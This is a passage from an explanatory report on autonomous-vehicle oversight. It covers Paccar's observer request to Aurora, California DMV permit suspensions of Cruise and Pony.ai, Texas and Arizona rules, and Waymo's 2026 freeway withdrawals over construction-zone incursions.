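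Paccar also had much less to gain than Aurora, whose whole business depends on removing the driver. Paccar sells ordinary trucks, and a few driverless Peterbilts in Texas were worth almost nothing to it compared with the harm one bad crash could do to the brand. The missing logo fits this explanation. Paccar had little to lose by waiting, because it wanted to build automated trucks in large numbers. Paul Konasewich, the general manager of its innovation centre, had said that the company wanted to build as many as customers could use, not just 100 or even 1,000.

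The evidence that warranty concerns were a motive is weaker. Paccar might not have wanted to provide a warranty for unfinished parts in trucks that another company had modified and approved, but neither company has mentioned this.

Paccar's objection does not extend to every driverless Peterbilt. Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026) reports that Atlas Energy Solutions runs Peterbilts with nobody in the cab on private roads in the Permian Basin, the oilfield of west Texas and New Mexico. Those trucks use technology from Kodiak, a competitor of Aurora. This suggests that a large part of Paccar's concern is the risk to the public and the lawsuits that come with it, but it is not conclusive because the Kodiak trucks may have different parts.

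Aurora had good reasons to agree. Paccar could not revoke a permit or take the trucks away, but Aurora needed a manufacturer able to build self-driving trucks by the thousand. Urmson also called the cost of complying "de minimis", and it plainly was for a company with three trucks on the road and an operating loss of $230 million that quarter. Aurora's agreement is therefore weak evidence that it privately doubted its system.

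### How the arrangement ended

When an analyst asked what it would take to remove the observer, Urmson replied that Aurora was already comfortable doing so. He expected Paccar to drop its request when it launched its own truck platform built for automated driving. Feight would not give a date for that launch, and told Paccar's investors that the company never discusses when products will enter production. Aurora had accepted a condition that only Paccar could lift. Because no public order backed the request, outsiders had no list of requirements they could use to track progress.

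The cost of observers would soon have stopped being trivial, because Aurora was planning for hundreds of trucks. Urmson put the labour cost of a human truck driver at about $1 a mile, so an observer in every cab would have used up much of the saving Aurora was offering its customers.

Aurora got out of the arrangement by changing trucks. In October 2025 it revealed that it had bought LT Series tractors from another manufacturer, International. Aurora's finance chief, David Maday, told analysts there was "no co-development partnership" behind the purchase, Transport Topics reported. Aurora was just a customer, so International presumably had less influence over how Aurora used the trucks. Aurora (2025) planned to complete a safety case for the new trucks and then haul freight in them without an observer, starting in the second quarter of 2026.

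With the new trucks, Aurora no longer needed Paccar's consent, but Paccar's concern about the parts still applied. International trucks need dependable backups for their steering and brakes as much as Peterbilts do. Aurora hired an outside firm, Roush, to convert the trucks, but Aurora itself had to make the case that the finished vehicles were safe.

Aurora unveiled the new fleet on 22 July 2026. The trucks do not need anyone in the cab, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026), although a roadside assistance specialist may ride in the back on longer routes. A spokeswoman said that these specialists are not observers and do not monitor the driving. Their job is much like that of the people who rode in the sleeper in the service's first weeks.

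On 28 July 2026, six days after the unveiling, Feight told analysts that Paccar still had "no plans to take the driver out" of its automated trucks for the time being. Paccar and Aurora are nevertheless still working together on a later generation of Aurora's hardware for Paccar's future platform. Aurora expects its supplier to start making that hardware in the second half of 2027. Trucking Dive reported that Aurora will phase out the older Peterbilts.

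Volvo has the same kind of influence over its own trucks and used it earlier. It has not let Aurora remove the safety drivers from the Volvo trucks that carry Aurora's system. Volvo plans to remove them in the first quarter of 2027.

### What should count as a driverless mile?

Aurora kept adding to its total of "driverless miles" while an observer sat in the driver's seat. The last two totals in the table come from its February 2026 shareholder letter and its July 2026 call with analysts (Aurora, 2026). The latest truck count is from Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

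| Date | Total "driverless" miles | Trucks | Person on board | Source for miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 6,000 | 1 at launch | Observer in the back on some trips | Urmson |
| End of June 2025 | Over 20,000 | 3 by July | Observer in the driver's seat after the May request | Aurora |
| Early October 2025 | Over 100,000 | 5 late that month | Observer in the driver's seat | Transport Topics |
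| January 2026 | Over 250,000 | 10 in December, then fewer | Observer in the driver's seat | Aurora |
| End of June 2026 | Nearly 440,000 | 25 in late July, a handful of them International | Observer in the driver's seat of the Peterbilts | Aurora |

FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* dates the nearly 440,000 miles to before the launch of the new fleet. If that is right, the driver's seat was empty for only the first 6,000 miles or so, and someone sat in it for more than 98 per cent of the total. A few early trips by International trucks could change that share slightly. Aurora aimed to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, and a fleet of that size would soon exceed the earlier mileage.

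Aurora's use of "driverless" is technically defensible. The standard scale of driving automation classifies a system by whether it handles its own fallback. If the Aurora Driver did all the driving and would have pulled over by itself after a failure, it was driverless even with a person in the driver's seat.

The observer's presence becomes a problem when the miles are used as evidence of safety. Aurora reports no collisions attributable to its system over 440,000 miles. By the same calculation as before, that rules out a collision rate worse than about one in 147,000 miles. But an observer was aboard for nearly all of that distance, so the result reflects the truck and the observer together. If an observer braked in time to prevent a collision that an empty truck would have had, the crash record would look the same as if the observer had not needed to brake.

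A mile in which the observer never touched the controls is almost as informative as a mile with an empty driver's seat. It is unclear how many miles involved an observer touching the controls, or whether those miles were counted. Excluding them would make the system look better than it was, because they would include the times an observer thought it needed help.

Aurora does distinguish between driving with and without an observer when it discusses its finances. In the February letter, it tied its 2026 revenue forecast to driverless operations "without a partner-requested observer", and it describes the new fleet as running "without a person behind the wheel". It could divide its mileage the same way and give the number of takeovers for the miles with an observer in the driver's seat. California already separates test miles with a person at the wheel from those without, but Aurora drove its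 miles in other states, so it chose for itself what to count.

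## How can a regulator send a driverless company back to supervised driving?

A regulator that issues driving permits can require a company to put someone back in the driver's seat, whereas Paccar could only ask Aurora to do so. California's DMV has done this by suspending a company's permits to drive without a person at the wheel, which left it with only the permit that requires one. Since April 2026, the DMV has also been able to order a company to put a person in its vehicles without suspending any of its permits.

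### California's layers of permits

The lowest layer is the drivered testing permit. The California DMV's final 2026 testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, allow a company with this permit to run its automated system on public roads if a driver it has trained and certified sits at the wheel. The company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The next layer, the driverless testing permit, allows tests with an empty driver's seat. Both permits last two years, and neither lets a company charge for rides.

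The deployment permit, which is for commercial service, has no expiry date under the California DMV's final deployment rules (*Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*). It lasts until the company surrenders it or the DMV suspends or revokes it.

A company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry the public. The commission runs its own pilot and deployment programmes, with and without safety drivers. The law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), notes that the DMV's new rules did not change the commission's requirements.

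| Permission | Issued by | What it allows | What remains if the company loses only this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered testing permit | DMV | Testing with a safety driver, without fares | No testing of either kind |
| Driverless testing permit | DMV | Testing with an empty driver's seat, without fares | Supervised testing, plus commercial service if the company has a deployment permit |
| Deployment permit | DMV | Commercial service | Testing with or without a safety driver, without fares |
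| Passenger-service permits | Public Utilities Commission | Carrying the public | Driving without public passengers |

To put a driver back in every car, the DMV has to suspend both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. A company that loses only its deployment permit can no longer sell rides, but it can still test empty cars. Losing the drivered testing permit ends testing both with and without a driver, because the 2026 rules require a company to hold that permit to keep its driverless one.

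### The orders against Cruise

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless testing and deployment permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the deployment permit cited two grounds from the rules then in force: the vehicles' performance showed they were "not safe for the public's operation" (reprinted in The Auto Channel, 2023), and Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. Either ground allowed the DMV to suspend a permit immediately, whereas a company would have had 30 days' notice for lesser violations, such as failing to keep up its insurance.

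A second *Order of Suspension* (2023) from the California DMV covered driverless testing. It relied on two rules, one about acts or omissions that make a company's testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and one that provides for immediate suspension when public safety requires it.

Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. The Public Utilities Commission then suspended its permission to carry public passengers, paying or not, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. Cruise could therefore still run its automated system in California, but only with its own test driver at the wheel and no public passengers.

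The rules let Cruise object to its suspension, but on unfavorable terms. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) shows both the old and new wording. Under the old rules, a company had five days to request a hearing after an immediate suspension, and the department had to hold it within 21 days of the request, with the suspension still in force. The DMV's director, or an officer chosen from the department's own staff, ran the hearing, and the company had to show why the suspension should not continue. The 2026 rules keep the deadlines but drop the sentence that put this burden on the company.

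To get its deployment permit back, Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". The department asked about the disclosure as well as the engineering, so supervised driving alone could not have met its demands.

The 2026 wording on reinstatement is looser than the old rule. The DMV now has to verify that the company "has described how the deficiencies" have been addressed, and must lift the order once it is satisfied. The change may be small in practice, since the DMV can reject a description that lacks evidence. But a company could now argue that a description is enough, whereas the old rule clearly required it to take action.

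### Pony.ai's two losses

Pony.ai, a robotaxi company that tested in both China and California, first lost its California permit to test without drivers. Six months later, for a different reason, it also lost its permit to test with drivers.

Pony.ai received its driverless testing permit on 21 May 2021, for designated roads in three cities, according to TMTPost's *Pony.ai Loses Autonomous Driving Test Permit in California*. At 10:50 a.m. on 28 October, one of its cars turned right onto Fremont Boulevard in Fremont, began changing lanes to the left, and hit the centre divider and a traffic sign. No other vehicle was involved. NHTSA recorded that the car was driving without a safety driver at the time, so the DMV's response was, strictly speaking, a reversal of driverless operation.

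On 19 November, the DMV notified Pony.ai that it was suspending the company's driverless permit, which covered 10 cars. Pony.ai could still test with safety drivers. The department had never suspended a driverless permit before, according to South China Morning Post's *California suspends Pony.ai's driverless testing permit after solo collision*. The newspaper added that it was unclear which aspect of the crash had prompted the suspension.

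The federal regulator, NHTSA, instead opened an audit query into Pony.ai's crash reporting. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes by set deadlines. Pony.ai had filed its first report on 12 November, 15 days after the crash, and filed again on 17 November.

In March 2022, Pony.ai agreed to recall three vehicles over the software fault behind the crash, according to The Robot Report. The vehicles had already been repaired, so the recall put the fix on the public record. Two months later, the driverless permit was still suspended. The DMV may have wanted more than a repair, or Pony.ai may not have finished making its case.

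Pony.ai's second permit loss concerned its safety drivers, not its software. When the company applied to renew its drivered permit in May 2022, the DMV checked the drivers' records and found "numerous violations on the driving records of active Pony.ai safety drivers", according to a DMV spokesperson quoted by UPI (2022). The department concluded that the company had failed to monitor those records and immediately revoked the permit. According to The Robot Report, the concerns involved three of the 71 safety drivers for Pony.ai's 41 test vehicles.

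With the driverless permit already suspended, Pony.ai now had no permission to test its automated system on California's public roads. The company said it was trying to fully understand what had happened and that testing in China was continuing as normal.

The stronger justification for revoking the whole permit is that Pony.ai had not noticed the problem with the three drivers on its own. A safety driver protects the public only if the company checks that the person is fit for the job, and the DMV could not know what else Pony.ai had failed to check. Without that justification, revocation looks harsh, since the three were about 4 per cent of the drivers and the DMV could have asked the company to remove them. The 2026 rules make the duty to check explicit by requiring companies to enrol their test drivers in a state programme that alerts employers to changes in a driver's record, and to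 immediately remove any driver who stops meeting the requirements.

The case also shows a weakness in treating supervised driving as a safe fallback. When the DMV suspended the driverless permit in 2021, Pony.ai was left relying on its safety drivers, but the department didn't find fault with how the company monitored them until the renewal six months later. A regulator that sends a company back to supervised driving because of a crash should probably check the drivers' records, training and working hours at the same time.

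### What the DMV can do under the 2026 rules

The DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, after three rounds of public comment on successive drafts. They allow it to restrict a permit when the problem does not require a full suspension. For a deployment permit, the California DMV lists four kinds of restriction:

- a smaller daily fleet, in all or part of the area where the company operates;
- a narrower operational design domain, for example by area, road type or weather;
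- shorter operating hours;
- a test driver or "support personnel" in the vehicle.

The list is open-ended. The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also mentions speed limits, which are not among its four items. According to CBS News, the DMV imposed a limit by road type in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways.

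The fourth item is the most direct way to bring back a driver. If the DMV suspends a company's deployment permit, as it did with Cruise, the company falls back on its testing permits, which do not allow fares. A company under a restriction keeps its deployment permit, so as far as the DMV is concerned, it could keep selling rides with a driver in each car, though it would still need the right permission from the Public Utilities Commission.

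The rules define a test driver in detail but not support personnel. Support personnel could presumably sit in the back and help passengers, or call for assistance if the car stopped. The Aurora and Paccar case showed that the difference between the two roles can matter a great deal, so a useful order would have to specify the person's seat, controls and duties.

The California DMV usually gives 30 days' notice before restricting or suspending a deployment permit. It gives 15 days' notice before suspending or revoking a testing permit. It can act immediately when it finds an "imminent hazard", which it defines as a condition substantially likely to cause or worsen a severe injury before an investigation can be completed. For deployment permits, the imminent hazard ground replaced the one about unsafe performance that the DMV had used against Cruise.

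The new test may be harder to meet. Crashes like the one in San Francisco were so rare that Cruise could have argued a second was unlikely during the few weeks of an investigation. But the DMV would have had good answers, because the definition expressly covers making an injury worse, as the Cruise car did, and misrepresenting safety information is still a separate ground for immediate suspension.

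The department can also immediately suspend deployment of vehicles with an open federal recall of their automated driving system, but only those vehicles. If the recall is for a software fault, the suspension can stop the affected cars until the company has installed the update.

The rules give the DMV better ways to find out what happened. It can send a company a notice asking for details, video and software versions, and can shorten the deadline after a death or serious injury. It can suspend a company for failing to respond or for submitting misleading information. A standard request for a full account and video of every serious collision would make it much harder for a company to benefit from the DMV not asking the right question, as Cruise briefly did.

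Companies must keep at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, but the rule sets no minimum for the period afterwards. This matters because the worst part of the Cruise crash began almost two seconds after the impact. The DMV can ask for later footage, and companies normally have it, but the rule does not require them to keep it.

Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance when they see a vehicle break a traffic law while driving itself. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous. The section of the rules that creates these notices sets no fine, so they work more like complaints to the licensing authority, although Rodriguez (2026) called them traffic tickets in *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous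 trucks get testing green light*. A single notice may lead only to a request for information, but repeated notices about the same error could support a restriction.

Emergency geofencing also took effect in July. A police, fire or other emergency official can send a company a message marking out an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The deadline does not cover the time the cars take to leave. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department changed its draft after objections that it went beyond the 2024 law that introduced geofencing. A geofence is temporary and does not put a driver back in any car, but ignoring one can lead to a restriction or suspension.

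### Texas and Arizona

California's orders apply only within the state. Cruise chose to pause its driverless cars in Texas and Arizona in October 2023, although neither state had suspended it.

Texas had no driverless permit when Aurora launched its driverless trucks there in April 2025. Under a 2017 law, Senate Bill 2205, a vehicle could drive itself with nobody on board if it could obey traffic laws, carried a recording device, and had registration and insurance. Cities could not add their own requirements. Aurora therefore needed no state approval to remove the driver, and state officials could not have made it put one back by withdrawing a permit.

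Texas has since moved closer to California's approach. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, has since 2026 required companies to obtain authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before operating commercial vehicles without a human driver. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation if a company's vehicles endanger the public. Vehicles with a human driver do not need it, so a company suspended in Texas can still run supervised vehicles, much as Cruise could in California. The main difference is that the Texas authorisation law does not stop a company from charging for supervised trips.

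Arizona relies on a company's own declaration. Under House Bill 2813, passed in 2021, an operator of driverless vehicles gives the state a plan for dealing with police and other emergency services. It also submits a written statement that its vehicles meet the legal requirements, including obeying traffic laws and stopping safely if the system fails. The law has no series of permits that the state could take away one at a time.

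Arizona can still act against a company. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe with a safety driver on board, and the governor, Doug Ducey, suspended all of Uber's testing in the state. Requiring a safety driver would have made no sense, because the car already had one. But the episode also shows that, without intermediate penalties, the state's response could be as broad as a full suspension.

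The Texas and Arizona approaches let companies start sooner and spare the state much of the work of reviewing applications. But they leave regulators with less information when something goes wrong, because the company never had to submit a detailed safety case whose commitments officials could compare with its conduct. NHTSA can seek a recall in any state, but it does not issue permits for driverless operation, so it cannot move a company back to a lower permit level as California can.

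### Do graded penalties fix the fault?

The best argument for graded penalties is that a regulator can impose the milder ones sooner. The Cruise and Pony.ai suspensions each came 22 days after the crash. A regulator whose only penalty could shut down a business has good reason to investigate thoroughly first, but the cars may keep driving in the meantime. An order to put safety drivers in the cars for two weeks is easier to issue early and to withdraw if the investigation finds nothing wrong. In Cruise's case, an early order would still have depended on the DMV finding out about the dragging.

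The DMV can also limit a restriction to the conditions that cause the problem. If a system makes mistakes only in heavy rain, the DMV can keep it off the road when it rains and let the company operate normally otherwise. Regulators can apply the same approach to expansion. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) says the city had wanted the Public Utilities Commission to make companies meet safety requirements before they could expand there. Expanding in steps would have meant fewer vehicles on the road when a serious fault appeared.

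The main objection to sending a company back to supervised driving is that it punishes the company without repairing anything. Pony.ai's suspension did not fix its cars' software, which the company repaired itself. Cruise's collision software also needed an update rather than months of driving with a person at the wheel. A long return to supervised driving can even slow the repair if the company loses the income that pays its engineers.

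Returning a driver has purposes besides repair, so this objection is not decisive. The driver can protect the public while engineers find the cause, and the suspended permit gives the company a strong reason to explain what it has done. But a driver protects the public only from failures that a person could prevent. An attentive person could probably have stopped the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian, but could do much less about a hidden fault in a backup brake and nothing about a misleading report to the DMV.

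Graded penalties are hardest to apply when a company's reports are misleading. The DMV has to know what the fault is to choose a restriction that fits it, and most of the evidence comes from the company. If the company has withheld some of that evidence, the department cannot tell whether a limit on hours or road types would be enough, so a full suspension of driverless operation is easier to defend, even if the known engineering fault is narrow.

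The new reporting rules create another difficulty because companies have to report fewer disengagements. California used to require a report every time a test vehicle left automated mode, including when a safety driver took over as a precaution. The 2026 rules require one only when the driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. The California DMV said in a statement that the old figures gave no meaningful insight into safety.

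Takeovers that a safety driver makes as a precaution are among the most useful evidence about a company that the DMV has just sent back to supervised driving, although counting them could make a cautious company with quick drivers look worse than a careless one. If a safety driver steers away from a construction zone that the system was about to enter, the company may not count this as a malfunction and could leave it out of the monthly report. When the DMV orders a driver back into a car, it could require the company to report every takeover related to the original fault, along with a simulation of what the car would have done without the driver. The 2026 rules already let the department ask for data before it lifts a restriction.

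## Why did Waymo's driverless cars leave the freeways twice in 2026?

Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways across the United States in May 2026, and again in November, because they kept entering lanes and ramps that road crews had closed. Waymo chose to make the first withdrawal, and the cars returned that summer with new software. The second followed an order from the California DMV, after three more cars drove into a closure. Since then, Waymo's automated cars have used freeways only with a company safety driver at the wheel.

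### How Waymo opened the freeways to the public

Before offering public freeway rides, Waymo spent years on supervised driving and then gave driverless rides to employees and guests. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, the company also tested its system in simulated freeway scenarios and worked out procedures with the California Highway Patrol. The California Public Utilities Commission gave its approval in March 2024, but Waymo didn't open freeway rides to the public until 20 months later.

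Waymo launched driverless freeway trips in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that the trips would be available 24 hours a day, at first to riders who had signed up to try new features. In a statement printed by Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo credited the launch to its experience, testing and "extensive operational preparation". It later extended freeway service to Miami and Austin.

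Running all night probably made construction zones a bigger problem for Waymo. Road crews often close freeway lanes at night, when traffic is light, so a car that runs all night is likely to meet more closures than one that drives only by day.

### The May withdrawal and the recall

Waymo gave its account of the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form companies use to report a defect and its remedy to the federal regulator. The table also includes the two November incidents that the DMV cited, as Potter described them.

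| Date in 2026 | Place | What the cars did | What followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, six times in all | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations | NHTSA |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles | NHTSA |
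| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active construction closure | DMV order of 11 November | Potter |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | One car tried to pass patrol cars that were slowing traffic | DMV order of 11 November | Potter |

News outlets reported two withdrawals in 2026, but Waymo had already restricted freeway driving in April. Its Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents on 20 April and kept the limits in place until the company had improved how its cars got information about freeway closures and responded to them. The recall report does not give the extent of those limits or the date they ended. Any changes Waymo made did not prevent the failure in the Bay Area a month later.

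In Phoenix, the cars had missed signs at closed ramps, but in the Bay Area they crossed a line of cones into an adjacent closed lane. One passenger, whose post Barmann reprinted, wrote that a Waymo had "blasted through cones", swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police. The recording was mostly audio, so the details come from the passenger's account, but the post fits Waymo's own description of cars driving between cones.

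Waymo's committee stopped the freeway driving on 19 May. The company's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered every vehicle that used Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, as expected for a fault in shared software. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes an interim measure that restricted only freeway driving, so the vehicles could still carry passengers on surface streets.

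According to the recall report, a car might enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed because the system fails to recognise the zone or puts too much weight on avoiding some other hazard on the freeway.

The second fault may come from how the software scores possible paths. Path-planning software typically compares several paths and gives each a penalty. Hitting a truck carries a large penalty and clipping a cone a much smaller one, which is sensible on a city street, where a stray cone is just an obstacle. On a freeway, a row of cones may be all that separates traffic from people on foot. If the software treats those cones as small obstacles instead of as the edge of the road, an empty closed lane can score well as an escape route whenever something ahead seems dangerous. This mechanism is plausible but not established, because the report does not describe the software in this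 much detail.

The remedy had several parts:

- better recognition of freeway construction zones;
- a higher priority for those zones relative to other hazards;
- a lower speed when the car detects that it may be in one;
- a better response to emergency vehicles, also when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone;
- operational changes to identify planned closures earlier and to let remote assistants do more if a car enters one.

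Waymo evidently allowed for some cars entering closures, since slowing down and calling for help matter only after a car has done so. That was prudent, but neither measure helps much if the car doesn't recognise the closure.

Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and finished by 29 June. It told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) dated the return to 29 July. *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (KSTE, 2026) listed Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles as the cities where freeway operations resumed. Both dates can be right if Waymo drove on freeways without public passengers for the five weeks in between, as it had before the original launch. The recall report does not specify whether anyone sat at the wheel during that time.

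### The November order

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, six days after the Burlingame incident and one day before the first anniversary of the freeway launch. For both Cruise and Pony.ai, the suspension came 22 days after the crash. The Waymo order became public on 17 November.

The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard", which allowed the order to take effect immediately. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quoted DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman, who cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones containing workers, vehicles and equipment. Groveman said the latest incidents happened after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The recall report attributes the May restriction to Waymo's own committee, so it is unclear whether the DMV had also imposed one.

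Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt on US 101 and its cars had not hit anything. An imminent hazard has to make a severe injury substantially likely, so an order based on two incidents without a collision is a fairly bold use of that test.

But the absence of injuries is only limited evidence of safety. The table lists 16 entries into construction zones. Even if none of them hurt anyone, and even if each counts as an independent trial, the injury rate could still be as high as about one in six entries, at 95 per cent confidence. A car moving at freeway speed among people on foot can easily kill someone. Since the entries had continued after two rounds of corrections, the DMV also had good reason to expect another soon.

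Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. They may well have been rare relative to all the company's freeway trips, but neither Waymo's statement nor the DMV's gives the number of freeway trips or of construction zones that the cars passed correctly. Waymo's overall crash record, which by its own figures is much better than that of human drivers, combines all kinds of roads, so it doesn't show how rare these episodes were on freeways.

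Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides outside California, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to "evaluate our performance". Waymo had no choice in California, so the pause elsewhere is better evidence of the company's own view. It may have doubted that its summer repair was good enough. It may also have wanted to avoid publicity from a similar incident in Phoenix while negotiating with the DMV.

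Waymo continued its surface-street service, which provides more than half a million trips a week. The main effect on passengers was longer trips. Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026) reported that the Waymo app was warning riders to San Francisco International Airport that the trip would take longer without the freeway. In August, the state had cleared Waymo to explore routes into the East Bay and North Bay, which are hard to reach from San Francisco without a freeway.

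### Does the order cover cars with a specialist at the wheel?

The order covers only driverless cars, although some news reports suggest otherwise. KQED wrote that the DMV had restricted Waymo from "operating or testing its autonomous vehicles" on freeways, and Paoletto wrote that the company's autonomous vehicles could not drive on them at all. Taken literally, both descriptions would include test cars with a specialist at the wheel, which are still autonomous vehicles under California's rules.

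MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the fullest account of the DMV's statement, reports that the department restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits. The order barred Waymo from operating or testing "driverless vehicles" on any California freeway. Focal News also described the order as covering driverless deployment and driverless testing. Neither article mentions Waymo's drivered testing permit.

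Waymo's conduct fits this reading. A day after the announcement, Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company was still testing on freeways with specialists. Neither Sataua nor Potter names the states where it was testing, but the order leaves such testing legal in California.

The DMV's new rules would have allowed it to require a test driver in Waymo's cars. Instead, it restricted the cars by road type. Test drivers returned as a side effect, because the only automated driving the order still allowed on freeways was supervised. For people working on US 101, the two kinds of order have much the same effect, but a requirement to carry a driver might have let Waymo keep selling freeway rides.

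### Why are freeway closures so hard?

Automated cars compare what their sensors detect with a stored map of lanes and ramps. A closure makes part of that map wrong, sometimes within minutes, because the map still shows a closed ramp as open. A company can add planned closures in advance, but crews start early, finish late and move their cones as they work, and emergency closures aren't scheduled at all. The Phoenix incidents involved planned closures, which should have been easier to avoid than emergency ones.

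The car therefore has to recognise many closures from cones and signs. Crews usually place cones farther apart on fast roads than on city streets, with gaps that can be several car lengths long. A human driver sees the cones as a line that nobody should cross, but a computer that processes each cone separately may detect enough room to drive between them, as the seven cars in the Bay Area did.

A car at freeway speed has little time to correct a mistake, and braking distance grows with the square of speed. If a car brakes hard, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, it needs about 30 feet to stop from 25 miles per hour but about 200 feet from 65. With gentler braking, at 0.3 times gravity, the distances are about 70 and 470 feet. Before it starts braking, a car at 65 miles per hour also covers 95 feet for every second the system takes to recognise the closure. The sensors must therefore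 detect cones and signs well over 500 feet away for the car to stop smoothly from that speed.

Stopping is also riskier on a freeway, where a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. On a city street, a car that can't handle a situation can usually pull over to the kerb or wait in its lane while traffic goes around it. The freeway shoulder is usually the best place to stop instead, but in a construction zone it may be closed, full of equipment or in use as a traffic lane. A car that has already passed the cones may have no option but to stop near the workers or drive on past them.

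Remote assistance is too slow to prevent most of these mistakes. Cruise's staff needed about five seconds to connect after the 2023 crash, and a car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers nearly 480 feet in that time. Remote staff may still be able to guide a car out of a closure once it has slowed down or stopped.

The incident on Interstate 280 involved a police traffic break, in which patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes with their lights flashing to hold back traffic, often so that a crew can clear the road ahead. There are no signs for drivers to stay back, and the lanes on either side of the patrol car may be open. A system that treats the patrol car as just another slow vehicle will try to get around it. According to Potter, a video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

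The summer software update may not have covered this situation. Waymo told NHTSA that the improved response to emergency vehicles applied when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and none of the reports places the traffic break in one. If so, the Interstate 280 incident exposed a related problem that the update did not address, while the US 101 incident looks more like a recurrence of the defect Waymo had repaired.

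Because the cars share software, they can also make the same mistake one after another. The 16 entries in the table happened on only four days. One day had a single entry, and the other three had at least three each. Human drivers misread construction zones too, but one driver's mistake doesn't make the next driver more likely to repeat it. A fleet can also avoid repeating a mistake, because the first car to enter a closure can alert the company, which can route the others away. This works only if someone notices the first mistake before the next car arrives.

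### What Waymo has to show

The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they could encounter within their operational design domain. It will review the company's corrections and keep the restriction if it finds remaining deficiencies or new information points to a continuing hazard. Its public statement gives no required mileage or decision date. The conditions are broader than the fault named in the recall, so another repair aimed only at construction zones would not be enough.

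Some of the evidence has to show what went wrong on US 101. Neither side's public statement describes how the three cars got into the closure. If the cars failed to recognise it, Waymo needs to improve how its system interprets signs and cones. If they recognised it and went in anyway to avoid something else, the system's priorities are still wrong. If Waymo could have known about the closure beforehand but hadn't sent the information to its cars, the fault lies in its operations.

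A few months without a known failure would not prove that the next repair works. The cars had not yet been repaired during the 150 days between the original launch and the first entry in the recall report's chronology. After the July return, 99 days passed before the incident on US 101. Freeway service was smaller in the early months, so the two periods are not strictly comparable, but they show that a fleet with this defect can go months without a known failure.

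Supervised driving is a better test here than it was for Cruise, because freeway construction is common. By the same formula as before, about 3,000 closures in a row without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures. The closures would all have to be different, because several cars with the same software passing the same cones amount to little more than one trial. Waymo would also have to simulate what would have happened without each takeover and count the bad outcomes as failures.

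Even a count of closures would not settle the matter permanently, because a later software update could change how the cars recognise cones or weigh one hazard against another. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Waymo could reduce the problem by replaying every known incident, along with a large set of staged closures, before each release.

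The freeway pause was still in force on 20 November, when Anderson (2026) reported on it in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*. No news of a return to freeways had appeared by early December.

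## Why do robotaxi companies start with drivers again in each new city?

Robotaxi companies also use safety drivers when they enter a new city, even if nothing has gone wrong, because their earlier safety case didn't cover the new city's streets, signals and local habits. They publish very little about what these drivers find, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of this phase is still a test and how much has become routine.

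### What can differ between cities

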